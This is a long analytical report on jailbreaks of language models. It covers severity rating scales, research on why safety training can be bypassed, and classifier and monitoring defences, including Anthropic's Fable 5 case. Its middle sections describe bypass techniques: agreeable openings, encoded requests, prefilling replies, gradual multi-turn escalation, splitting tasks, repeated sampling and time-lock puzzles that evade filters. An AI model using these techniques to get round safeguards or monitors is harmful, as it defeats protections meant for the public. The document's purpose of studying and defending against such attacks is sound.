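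A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests within the safety margin, or sometimes in the ambiguous region, but does not reach the core harmful behaviours. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks only one specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic called this minor. In its own tests, weaker models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls the incident an alleged narrow jailbreak. Both labels are defensible, although exploit development is on Anthropic's own list of high-risk activities that Fable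 should refuse, which counts against "minor". The results from weaker models concern uplift, whereas the diagram sorts requests by how harmful they look, and a request can look harmful while providing little uplift.

People who publicly claim a jailbreak seldom specify which kind it is. SecurityWeek reported that soon after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it. At the end of June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of the model and that all the jailbreaks reported so far were minor.

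"Universal" has no fixed meaning either. In the HackerOne challenge, it meant a single input that consistently got past the defences. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. A jailbreak can therefore count as universal even if it fails in other domains.

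Breadth matters because most serious attacks take several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them. As an invented example, suppose an offender needs the model's help with six steps and the technique succeeds or fails at each independently. If it works on half of all requests, it has less than a 2% chance of covering all six. That chance rises to about 18% if it works on 75% of requests, which is on the edge of FAR.AI's threshold, and to about 74% if it works on 95%. These figures are too low for a persistent offender, who can rephrase a question or find a missing step elsewhere. They still show why a developer might fix a universal jailbreak the same day but leave a narrow one until the following week.

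### Two severity scales

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes. The first, capability gain (also called uplift), runs from 0 to 4. A 4 requires output that matches the work of a domain expert or saves experts a lot of time, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score, because an attacker who gets twenty answers and needs an expert to pick out the two that work has gained less. If the capability gain is 0, the assessor stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

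The second axis, breadth, is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability gets 0. The third axis, ease of weaponization, measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. Skill here means skill at prompting models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking, and a jailbreak can require a lot of one and little of the other. The last axis, discoverability, gets full marks if the technique is already public and 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted researcher is keeping it confidential.

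The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level, which Anthropic may raise but not lower. It might raise it if a narrow, unreliable technique had still exposed a critical vulnerability in widely used software, if no fix were likely soon, or if combining the jailbreak with another made it worse. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a database attack that appears in common tutorials is CJS-0.

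The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026 and is taking comments until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on the framework before then. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. The four axes are nearly the same, but the scoring is different.

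| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain, breadth | Capability gain, capability scope |
| How easily it spreads and works | Ease of weaponization, discoverability | Ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Top score for capability gain | 4: expert-level output or much faster expert work | 3: attacks similar to those of a model without safeguards |
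| Capability gain of zero | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | Usual platform policies and security ratings apply |

The Forum scores every axis from 0 to 3 and treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This addresses a weakness of simple addition, which could give a high total to a jailbreak that helps only a little but is public, broad and easy to use. The Forum and Anthropic also use different reference points for the top capability gain score. If a model is better than public tools but well short of an expert, a jailbreak that removes all its restrictions could get the top score from the Forum but not from Anthropic.

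The Forum's standard for a broad jailbreak is lower than FAR.AI's for a universal one. The Forum gives a technique its top score for scope if it works without redesign in two entirely unrelated categories of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. Both scales cover only cybersecurity, so neither can rate a jailbreak that gives help with a pathogen, the case for which the single-offender argument is most plausible.

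### The moving baseline

Log4Shell is a vulnerability in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of programs use to record what they do. The vulnerability became public in December 2021 and let attackers take control of servers over the internet. Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the date affects a rating.

A jailbreak's severity depends partly on what other tools and models can already do. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could, an attacker would have gained a secret way into computers all over the world, and the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same vulnerability today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects it, so scoring stops and the jailbreak is graded CJS-0.

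This is the right way to measure uplift, but it means that a rating is valid only for the date it was made. Once open-weight models catch up with today's closed ones, some jailbreaks that are severe now could score zero, even if nobody has repaired the safeguard, because anyone could download an equally good model. A falling average score across a company's jailbreaks would therefore be weak evidence that its safeguards had improved.

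The example also shows that an assessor could go wrong by grading only the demonstration. If a researcher demonstrates a jailbreak on Log4Shell, the result is useless to an attacker, but the same technique might also help find a vulnerability that nobody knows about. Anyone grading the technique has to find out what else it unblocks. Anthropic showed that weaker models could produce what Amazon's researchers had obtained. It also concluded that the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities. Supporting that conclusion requires trying the technique on harder tasks, and outsiders have less opportunity to check it.

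### Who does the grading

Developers have an interest in low scores. When Anthropic classed the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 as minor, it had just lost nearly three weeks of sales of the model. Anthropic judges submissions to its bounty programme by its "sole criteria and discretion", which is reasonable for deciding what to pay for but wouldn't be for deciding whether the public is at risk. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it grades will lack credibility, and would rather see a body such as OWASP run it. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of OWASP's scoring project for AI vulnerabilities.

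The developers' best defence is that somebody has to distinguish serious jailbreaks from trivial ones, and they know their systems best. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told WIRED that a critical report was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. That is true, but readers can't tell whether it excuses Gemini unless someone grades those jailbreaks and publishes the reasons. A public scale at least lets outsiders dispute the grades, and an independent assessor could apply the Forum's axes as easily as a developer could. Government testers would be the natural choice when the details are too dangerous to publish.

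Independently assigned scores could still be inaccurate. Software security has had a similar scale for about twenty years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites research finding that using the severity score alone to decide what to fix was about as effective as choosing at random. The score left out whether anyone was exploiting a vulnerability and whether attackers could reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber predicts the same problem for jailbreak scores, since a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent with control of a company's servers. This argument is strong when applied to companies that deploy agents, but weaker when applied to an offender working from a private account, who supplies the tools and chooses the target.

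Grading a jailbreak against what is "available elsewhere" can understate its severity even when the grading is honest. Suppose that five companies offer equally capable models and the same technique jailbreaks all of them. Each company can truthfully say that an attacker could get the same help from the other four, so all five jailbreaks have a capability gain of zero, even though no tool besides these models provides that help. One careless company can also lower the scores of everyone else's jailbreaks, because the Forum's comparison includes other models with fewer safeguards.

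0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* takes almost the opposite approach. 0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty programme for AI models, gives a technique a higher score the more companies' models it breaks. A quarter of the score depends on the share of vendors affected and 15% on the share of models. The rest is split equally between how many subjects the technique works on and how good the answers are. In 0DIN's example, a technique that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers of 80% quality, scores 6.95 out of 10. If it broke every vendor's models, it would score 8.4, whereas under the capability-gain rule its score could fall to zero. 0DIN's formula has no term for uplift, so a technique that made every chatbot recite a well-known tutorial would also score well.

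A fairer baseline would leave out anything an attacker can get only by jailbreaking another model. Blocking an answer stops almost nobody if a competitor's model gives it in response to a plain request, but if that model also has to be jailbroken, both companies have something to fix and neither should be excused by the other's failure. This baseline wouldn't deal with a competitor that has no safeguards. For that problem, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* proposes a fixed minimum standard, a list of attacks that any leading model should withstand. A company can't meet this standard by pointing out that its competitors fail too. The attacks are publicly documented, and some developers already block them. However, passing doesn't make a model secure, and the standard doesn't measure how much harm would follow from a failure.

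## Why safety training can be bypassed

Users had been sharing jailbreaks for months before *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed the two explanations that researchers still use: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. According to both, jailbreaks result from how developers train models rather than from isolated mistakes that a developer could correct one at a time.

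### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives seldom conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. For example, Wei and colleagues tested prompts that tell the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. This instruction is harmless by itself, and post-training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written the phrase, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation, because people who have just agreed to something rarely decline in the next sentence. The first two objectives then favour an answer, despite the safety training.

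Mismatched generalisation arises because pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model learns to read rare languages, odd formats and standard computer encodings, but most of its examples of refusal are in ordinary prose. If someone puts a harmful request into an unusual form, the model may be able to follow it without having learned to refuse requests in that form. This would explain the harmful behaviour in rare languages that Bengio and colleagues reported.

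To test the two ideas, Wei and colleagues built jailbreaks from them and tried 30 methods, including controls, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The 32 harmful requests they used came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, so the developers had already had the chance to train against them. The researchers labelled the replies by hand.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
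| Agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Encoded request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Strongest combination for that model | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 methods works | 100% | 100% |

At least one of the three best methods worked on 96% of 317 new requests with GPT-4 and on 99% with Claude. None of these requests had been looked at while the attacks were being designed.

The controls are better evidence for the explanation than the high success rates are. When the researchers replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. Another method, which forbade the usual phrases of refusal, worked on 25% of requests, but on none when its rules were reversed. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, not just the presence of extra text, as competing objectives would predict.

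Claude's results also show why patching is slow. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed. Claude refused even a harmless request when the researchers attached one of these attacks to it. Other methods still worked on all 32 requests.

These results are from 2023, on models no longer considered capable. The researchers could not inspect how the companies had trained the models, and they described their confirmation of the two causes as indirect. They also counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its accuracy, so the figures are evidence that safety training can be bypassed, not that the answers provide uplift. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a prominent hypothesis and said the exact reasons for failure were not sufficiently understood.

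Even so, researchers still use the scheme. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sort attacks by the same two causes in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses mismatched generalisation to explain why a model may resist each of several techniques separately but fail when an attacker combines them. The combination is further from anything in the model's safety training.

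### Refusal in the first few words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token depends on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared models before and after safety training and found that most of the difference lay in the first few tokens of a reply. They called this shallow safety alignment.

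The safety-trained version of Llama-2 began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When researchers started each of the base version's replies with a short apology and refusal, its rate of harmful replies fell from 69% to 2%, even though it had no safety training. The base model had learned from ordinary text that an apology leads to a refusal, so safety training could achieve nearly all of its effect by making the apology likely.

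Safety training that changes only the start of a reply looks safer than it is. The probability of a whole reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of each later token given those before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety training lowers the chance of a harmful first token from 50% to 0.01% and changes nothing else. The chance of the complete harmful reply falls by a factor of 5,000, and the model will pass most tests. But if anything makes the reply start with that token, the model continues as it would have without safety training.

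Neither of the usual training methods corrects this. People who write example replies for training don't start to explain a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own replies, and a model that has learned to open with an apology rarely produces a harmful opening for the developer to penalise.

Some services let a customer write the beginning of the model's reply, as Anthropic's did in 2024. When Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2 the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57%. The agreeable opening in the 2023 experiments works in much the same way, except that the attacker has to get the model to write it. Shallow alignment also helps explain why a few dozen examples can undo safety training. When Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, the largest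 changes were again in the first tokens, and after six updates to the weights its rate of harmful replies had risen from 1.5% to 88%.

Developers can train models against shallow alignment. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on harmless material and 256 artificial examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. The attack of supplying the opening of a harmful reply then succeeded only 3% to 5% of the time, while the model's score for general usefulness fell only slightly. The improvement was smaller against a program that automatically searches for text to append to a request, whose success rate on the same set of requests fell from 37% to 18%.

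*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppresses unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method over the whole reply, with most of the advantage remaining well past the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state carries an increasingly clear signal of harm as a harmful reply gets longer, although the signal is hard to read from the reply's ordinary tokens. A model that has already failed to refuse may therefore still hold information that could stop it. Shallow alignment is thus a fault of particular training methods, and a developer who knows about it can reduce it.

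Refusal can also depend on too few parts of the network. Earlier work found that a few thousand of a model's units produce most of its refusals, and that people with the weights can disable them. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually switched these units off during further training, which forced the rest of the network to take over refusing. The resulting models better resisted both this kind of tampering and many ordinary jailbreak prompts, although the training included no jailbreak prompts. For some attacks, success rates fell by up to about 90%.

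### Long prompts and gradual escalation

A model adapts to its context, which is all the text it is processing, including the user's prompt and its own earlier replies. If a prompt contains several examples of a style, the model tends to continue in that style. The same ability lets a long prompt outweigh safety training.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, described this mathematically. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. Before any prompt, the ill-behaved component has a small weight α. Each sentence that is typical of the ill-behaved component counts as evidence for it and raises its weight. If each sentence adds about β to the logarithm of the odds, then after n sentences

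odds of ill-behaved to well-behaved ≈ α / (1 − α) × e^(βn)

The odds become even after about ln(1/α)/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments with Llama models that ln(1/α) lay between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If ln(1/α) is 18 and β is 6, the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of about one in 66 million, but each sentence multiplies its odds by about 400, so three sentences make the odds about even. If the behaviour were a million times rarer at the start, the prompt would need only two or three more sentences.

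In a test on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the model's behaviour shifted after roughly the number of sentences the formula predicted. A protective instruction at the start delayed the shift by about one sentence. The test covered attitudes, such as being disagreeable or opposing immigration, so it shows that context can overcome training, but not that three sentences would extract instructions for a weapon.

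If a user asks bluntly in a conversation and the model refuses, the refusal becomes part of the context and counts as evidence for the well-behaved component. Wolf and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the user then needs more text in total to jailbreak the model than with a single prompt.

Gradual escalation avoids this obstacle. *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes a family of methods that steer a model towards forbidden content over several turns. In one, which Microsoft researchers published in 2024, the user starts with harmless questions and builds each new one on the model's previous reply, asking for only a little more than the model has already provided. The context then contains the model's cooperative replies instead of refusals. Mismatched generalisation probably contributes too, because no single message has to look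 much like the harmful requests in safety training.

### Splitting a task into harmless parts

An attacker can also split a harmful task into requests that are each harmless. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this a mosaic prompt. Its main example is ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ordinary software also encrypts files and sends data over a network, so a user can ask for each function in a separate conversation and then combine them. Better safety training would not help much, because a model that refused each piece would also refuse a lot of normal programming.

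Splitting a request into parts requires the user to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. In the extreme case, a model that will print the letters of the alphabet will print every letter of a forbidden text, but only a person who already has the text could put them in order. Splitting therefore favours experts, who gain the least from a model's help, over the novices whom the single-offender argument is mostly about. The need for expertise is a weaker safeguard if the model will also explain the overall structure, which Glukhov and colleagues thought possible in practice.

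### Many attempts

Most chatbots choose each token partly at random, so repeating a prompt can work. If each of n independent tries has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for many users.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
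| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

A model that refuses 99.9% of the time would look excellent in a test that asked each question once. But someone who asked the same question 1,000 times would probably get an answer, and software can send those requests automatically.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measured how much a single test can miss. They gave 100 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, set so that each always produced its most likely next token. None gave a harmful reply. The researchers then followed other likely continuations and added up the probability of the harmful ones. The total was about 0.4% for two Qwen models and 21% for a Mistral model similar in size to the larger Qwen. They also wrapped each request in 18 known jailbreak templates and drew 100 replies per template. Three of the four models gave at least one harmful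 reply to every request.

Treating repeated tries as independent is a simplification, and the attacker's real chance of success can be lower. If the service always chooses the likeliest token, sending the same prompt 1,000 times gives the same result as sending it once. The chance of success can also vary between requests. An average of 0.1% might mean that every request has a 0.1% chance, or that one request in ten has a 1% chance and the rest have none. In the second case, 1,000 tries at a randomly chosen request succeed only about 10% of the time, and further tries add almost nothing. Even if tries are independent and each has a 0.1% chance, a developer who suspends the account after 50 tries limits the attacker's overall chance to about 5%, as long as the attacker has no second account.

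It can also fail in the attacker's favour. An attacker can learn something from a refusal about what to change, and some programs use one model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly in response to another model's replies. Later tries are then more likely to succeed than earlier ones, so the table understates the risk.

Repeated jailbreak attempts work best when success is easy to recognise. An attacker can run code to see whether it works, but a novice who finally gets an answer about a pathogen may be unable to tell whether it is correct.

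### What the impossibility proofs establish

Several researchers have tried to prove that no safeguard of a given type can stop every attack. If they are right, the bypass premise holds for as long as anyone offers a model to the public. But each proof rests on assumptions, and some proofs' assumptions describe real systems better than others.

Wolf and colleagues proved that if a model contains an ill-behaved component with any weight above zero, some prompt will make the whole model behave like that component. Training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it therefore leaves the model open to such a prompt. The proof assumes that this component stays distinguishable from the rest of the model however long the text becomes, and it covers only the model, not any classifiers used with it. The proof constructs the prompt from text produced by the ill-behaved component. In their experiment,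 the researchers had to approximate that component by retraining a copy of Llama to misbehave. An offender who had such a copy of the target model would not need to jailbreak the target. The offender might instead use a weaker open-weight model to write prompts for a stronger closed one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that these would work.

Glukhov and colleagues studied filters that read a model's output. They first considered Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide correctly for every possible program whether the program's behaviour is acceptable. They noted that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Their second result covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can carry out any reversible encoding the user describes, and that the filter has no information about which encodings the user can reverse. Any harmless-looking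 output could then be an encoded harmful one, so a filter that has to be certain must block everything or nothing. This result doesn't apply to a filter that also reads the user's instructions, but such a filter has to determine what those instructions will do.

They also showed that a model allowed only two different outputs could in principle leak a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. In practice, this would be very difficult. A thousand words of English, or two to three pages, take up roughly 48,000 binary digits in a standard encoding, so the attacker would need about 48,000 requests, and the model would have to compute the same hidden text without error every time.

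*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers prompt filters that run much faster than the model behind them. Developers want such filters because one as large as the model would roughly double the cost of every reply. The paper proves that these filters can be bypassed if time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe they do. These puzzles are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The model has time to solve it but the filter does not, so the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

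Ball and colleagues proved that some models exist for which no such filter works. They designed the model in the proof to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses turn into real ones, and cite a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that people had considered a theoretical curiosity until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. Their argument is a fair warning to anyone who expects a filter that uses little computation to be perfect, but it doesn't show that today's chatbots share the weakness of the model in the proof. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that can read the model's internal workings.

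The broadest claim comes from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025). Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. He treats a system's safeguards as a checker that tries to prove that a prompt breaks the developer's policy. He argues that any such checker will be unable to prove some truth about the forbidden prompts, and concludes that some prompt will always get through. He gives one version of the argument for prompts of unlimited length and another for the prompts of limited length that real systems accept. When NIST announced the work in June 2026, it summarised the result as showing that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts.

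Vassilev's proof does not show that every safeguard can be bypassed. The statement his checker cannot prove is about how short a computer program could be and still print a given prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. A safeguard could fail to prove that statement and still block the prompt. Some safeguards are also impossible to beat. For example, a product that accepts only ten approved prompts can't be jailbroken by an eleventh. Glukhov and colleagues discuss a similar design and point out that it turns the model into a large lookup table. The difficulty is stopping every harmful request while still answering nearly all the harmless ones, and Vassilev's theorem doesn't account for usefulness. His examples of ambiguity in ordinary language are a stronger reason to expect jailbreaks than the theorem is.

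The four proofs establish, under their assumptions, that a successful prompt exists, but not how much work it takes to find one. It might take an amateur ten minutes or a team of specialists a year. Vassilev says that his proof doesn't give attackers a method, and he wants developers to keep finding and repairing weaknesses until a new exploit requires more resources than attackers have. In the invented example of a hundred malicious users, the proofs would at most rule out a success rate of exactly zero. The rate could still be one half or one in a thousand.

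### Reasoning models and more capable models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it replies. Of the explanations above, this affects shallow alignment most, because the first tokens now belong to the reasoning, where a developer can train the model to examine the request before answering. But the reasoning is also text in the model's context, so if its first steps accept an attacker's false premise, a harmful reply may become more likely for the same reason that an agreeable opening makes it more likely.

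Most of the direct evidence comes from models unlike the leading systems of late 2026, so the measurements may not apply to those systems. Qi and colleagues studied Llama-2 and Gemma models, and the four models that Kapoor and colleagues tested in 2026 have at most eight billion parameters and reply without a separate reasoning stage. Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation are more likely to apply, since developers still train reasoning models to be helpful as well as safe, and still have far fewer examples of refusal than of everything else. But these explanations don't establish how often the weaknesses lead to a successful attack on a reasoning model.

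More capable models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak. In the 2023 tests, one popular role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with the more capable GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3. The encoded requests showed the opposite pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to decode them and gave harmful answers to only 3%, while GPT-4 could decode them and gave harmful answers to 34%. A more capable model may be better at detecting a user's intent, but it can also process more forms of request, which its safety training has to cover.

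Kapoor and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because two of the models they tested belong to the same family and differ mainly in size. The Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters were almost equally easy to jailbreak. Both assigned a probability of about 0.4% to harmful replies before any attack, and about 91% under the worst of the 18 templates. The Mistral model, also with 7 billion parameters, assigned a probability about fifty times higher than the Qwen models did before any attack. For small models, at least, how a developer trains a model seems to matter more than its size. FAR.AI's finding that safeguards differ widely between leading systems suggests the same.

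Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a weaker one can't detect harmful requests it can't interpret. Ball and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from cryptography. If both are right, a small, low-compute filter that checks only prompts and replies will fall further behind as models improve, and developers will have more reason to use filters that draw on the model's internal signals.

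## What classifiers, monitoring and account checks add

Some developers already run filters that monitor a model's internal signals, alongside several other checks on the same request. Each check uses different information, so one may catch a harmful request that another misses.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user with no training in chemistry asks a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical. An input classifier reads the request before the model responds and will probably block it if the wording is plain. The classifier may miss the request if the user scatters pieces of it through a long, otherwise harmless text, because nothing there looks like a forbidden question until the model puts the pieces together.

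If the request gets through, the model may still refuse. It can use the whole conversation to interpret an odd request, but the attacker's prompt is designed to manipulate the model.

The developer can check the model's reasoning and internal signals while it works on a reply. Software can monitor the written reasoning and catch a harmful plan before any of it appears in the answer, though the Frontier Model Forum warns that models may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. A probe is a very simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Probes take almost no compute to run and can detect a problem even when the request and the reply both look innocent. However, the developer generally has to retrain a probe for each new version of the model, and the probe may do badly on requests unlike those in its training data.

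An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. If the user has gotten the model to disguise its answer, a classifier that checks only the answer may not flag it.

Once the user has the answer, the developer can only review the conversation. Software searches the logs for patterns, such as one person asking about successive steps of the same process, and staff read some of what it flags. The Forum thinks people may judge ambiguous cases better than automated checks do, but human review is slow, and users may not want strangers reading their conversations. A review can't take back an answer, but it can lead the developer to ban the account. Since making a weapon takes many steps, a ban after the third question may still keep the user from getting the remaining answers. But a banned user can try to open another account, and someone who spreads the questions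 over several accounts from the start is harder to notice.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals or scaling up their production (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). A language model without refusal training writes requests that cover all the categories, along with harmful and harmless replies. Software then creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and adding known jailbreak techniques, and another model invents further attacks. Anthropic mixes in harmless conversations written by contractors and trains language models to tell permitted content from restricted content.

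The output classifier predicts, after every token, whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the prediction crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply. Because the training data is generated from written rules, staff can respond to a new threat by adding a category and generating new examples. The rules also include permitted categories to limit false alarms. If the rules omit a dangerous subject, the training data will have no examples of it, and the classifier may miss it.

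In a trial published in January 2025, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype classifier system guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for getting the model to answer ten forbidden CBRN questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody submitted a technique that got answers to all ten. One report appeared to show such a technique, but the result was due to a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

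The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a lighter version that covered only chemical weapons. People had spent 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, but the lighter version was tested on jailbreaks that software had assembled from known and new techniques. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The lighter version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the computing cost.

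Later testing found that attackers could exploit the separation between the input and output classifiers by splitting a request into scattered pieces or disguising an answer. Such attacks also make the model perform worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack of this kind and to 49% under another. The paper's successor system reads each reply together with the request. A probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide what to block. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1%.

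Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the successor. They found one technique that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none that got answers to all eight. Red-teamers had found 13 such techniques in 695,000 attempts on an earlier system. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce three or four, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The evidence that the successor is harder to jailbreak is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper.

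### Claude Fable 5

Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, uses this two-stage design in its classifiers for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists three other areas where new classifiers trigger: biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs), and the development of leading AI models. Anthropic's apps notify users when Opus 4.8 takes over a flagged request. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

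The fallback to Opus 4.8, an older public model, greatly reduces what an attacker can do but does not block attacks completely. In a test of writing attacks on known Firefox flaws, Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit in 8.8% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable without the extra safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the limitation when it says that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

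Anthropic widened the safety margin for Fable because it wanted to release the model's other abilities quickly. It says it blocks a large fraction of low-risk security requests, such as scans of publicly accessible systems, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a request whose disguise makes it look only a little less harmful than it is may still be blocked. After the Amazon researchers' report that led to Fable's temporary withdrawal, Anthropic trained a further classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

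When nobody tried to evade them, the cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to write exploits for the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done much of the work by then. In a separate internal test of mostly simple tasks, an automated attacker had 400 turns per task and could go back and try again when blocked. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*.

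Anthropic also keeps business customers' Fable data for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests and find false alarms. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that organisations in regulated industries need to check whether the policy fits their legal obligations before using the model for sensitive work.

### Why most alarms are false

A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the developer chooses the threshold score for blocking. Lowering the threshold widens the safety margin, so the classifier catches more attackers but also blocks more honest users. The following invented figures are for a million conversations, of which 100 are malicious.

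| Safety margin | Malicious, caught | Malicious, missed | Harmless, blocked | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 80 | 20 | 500 | 14% |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Wide | 99 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

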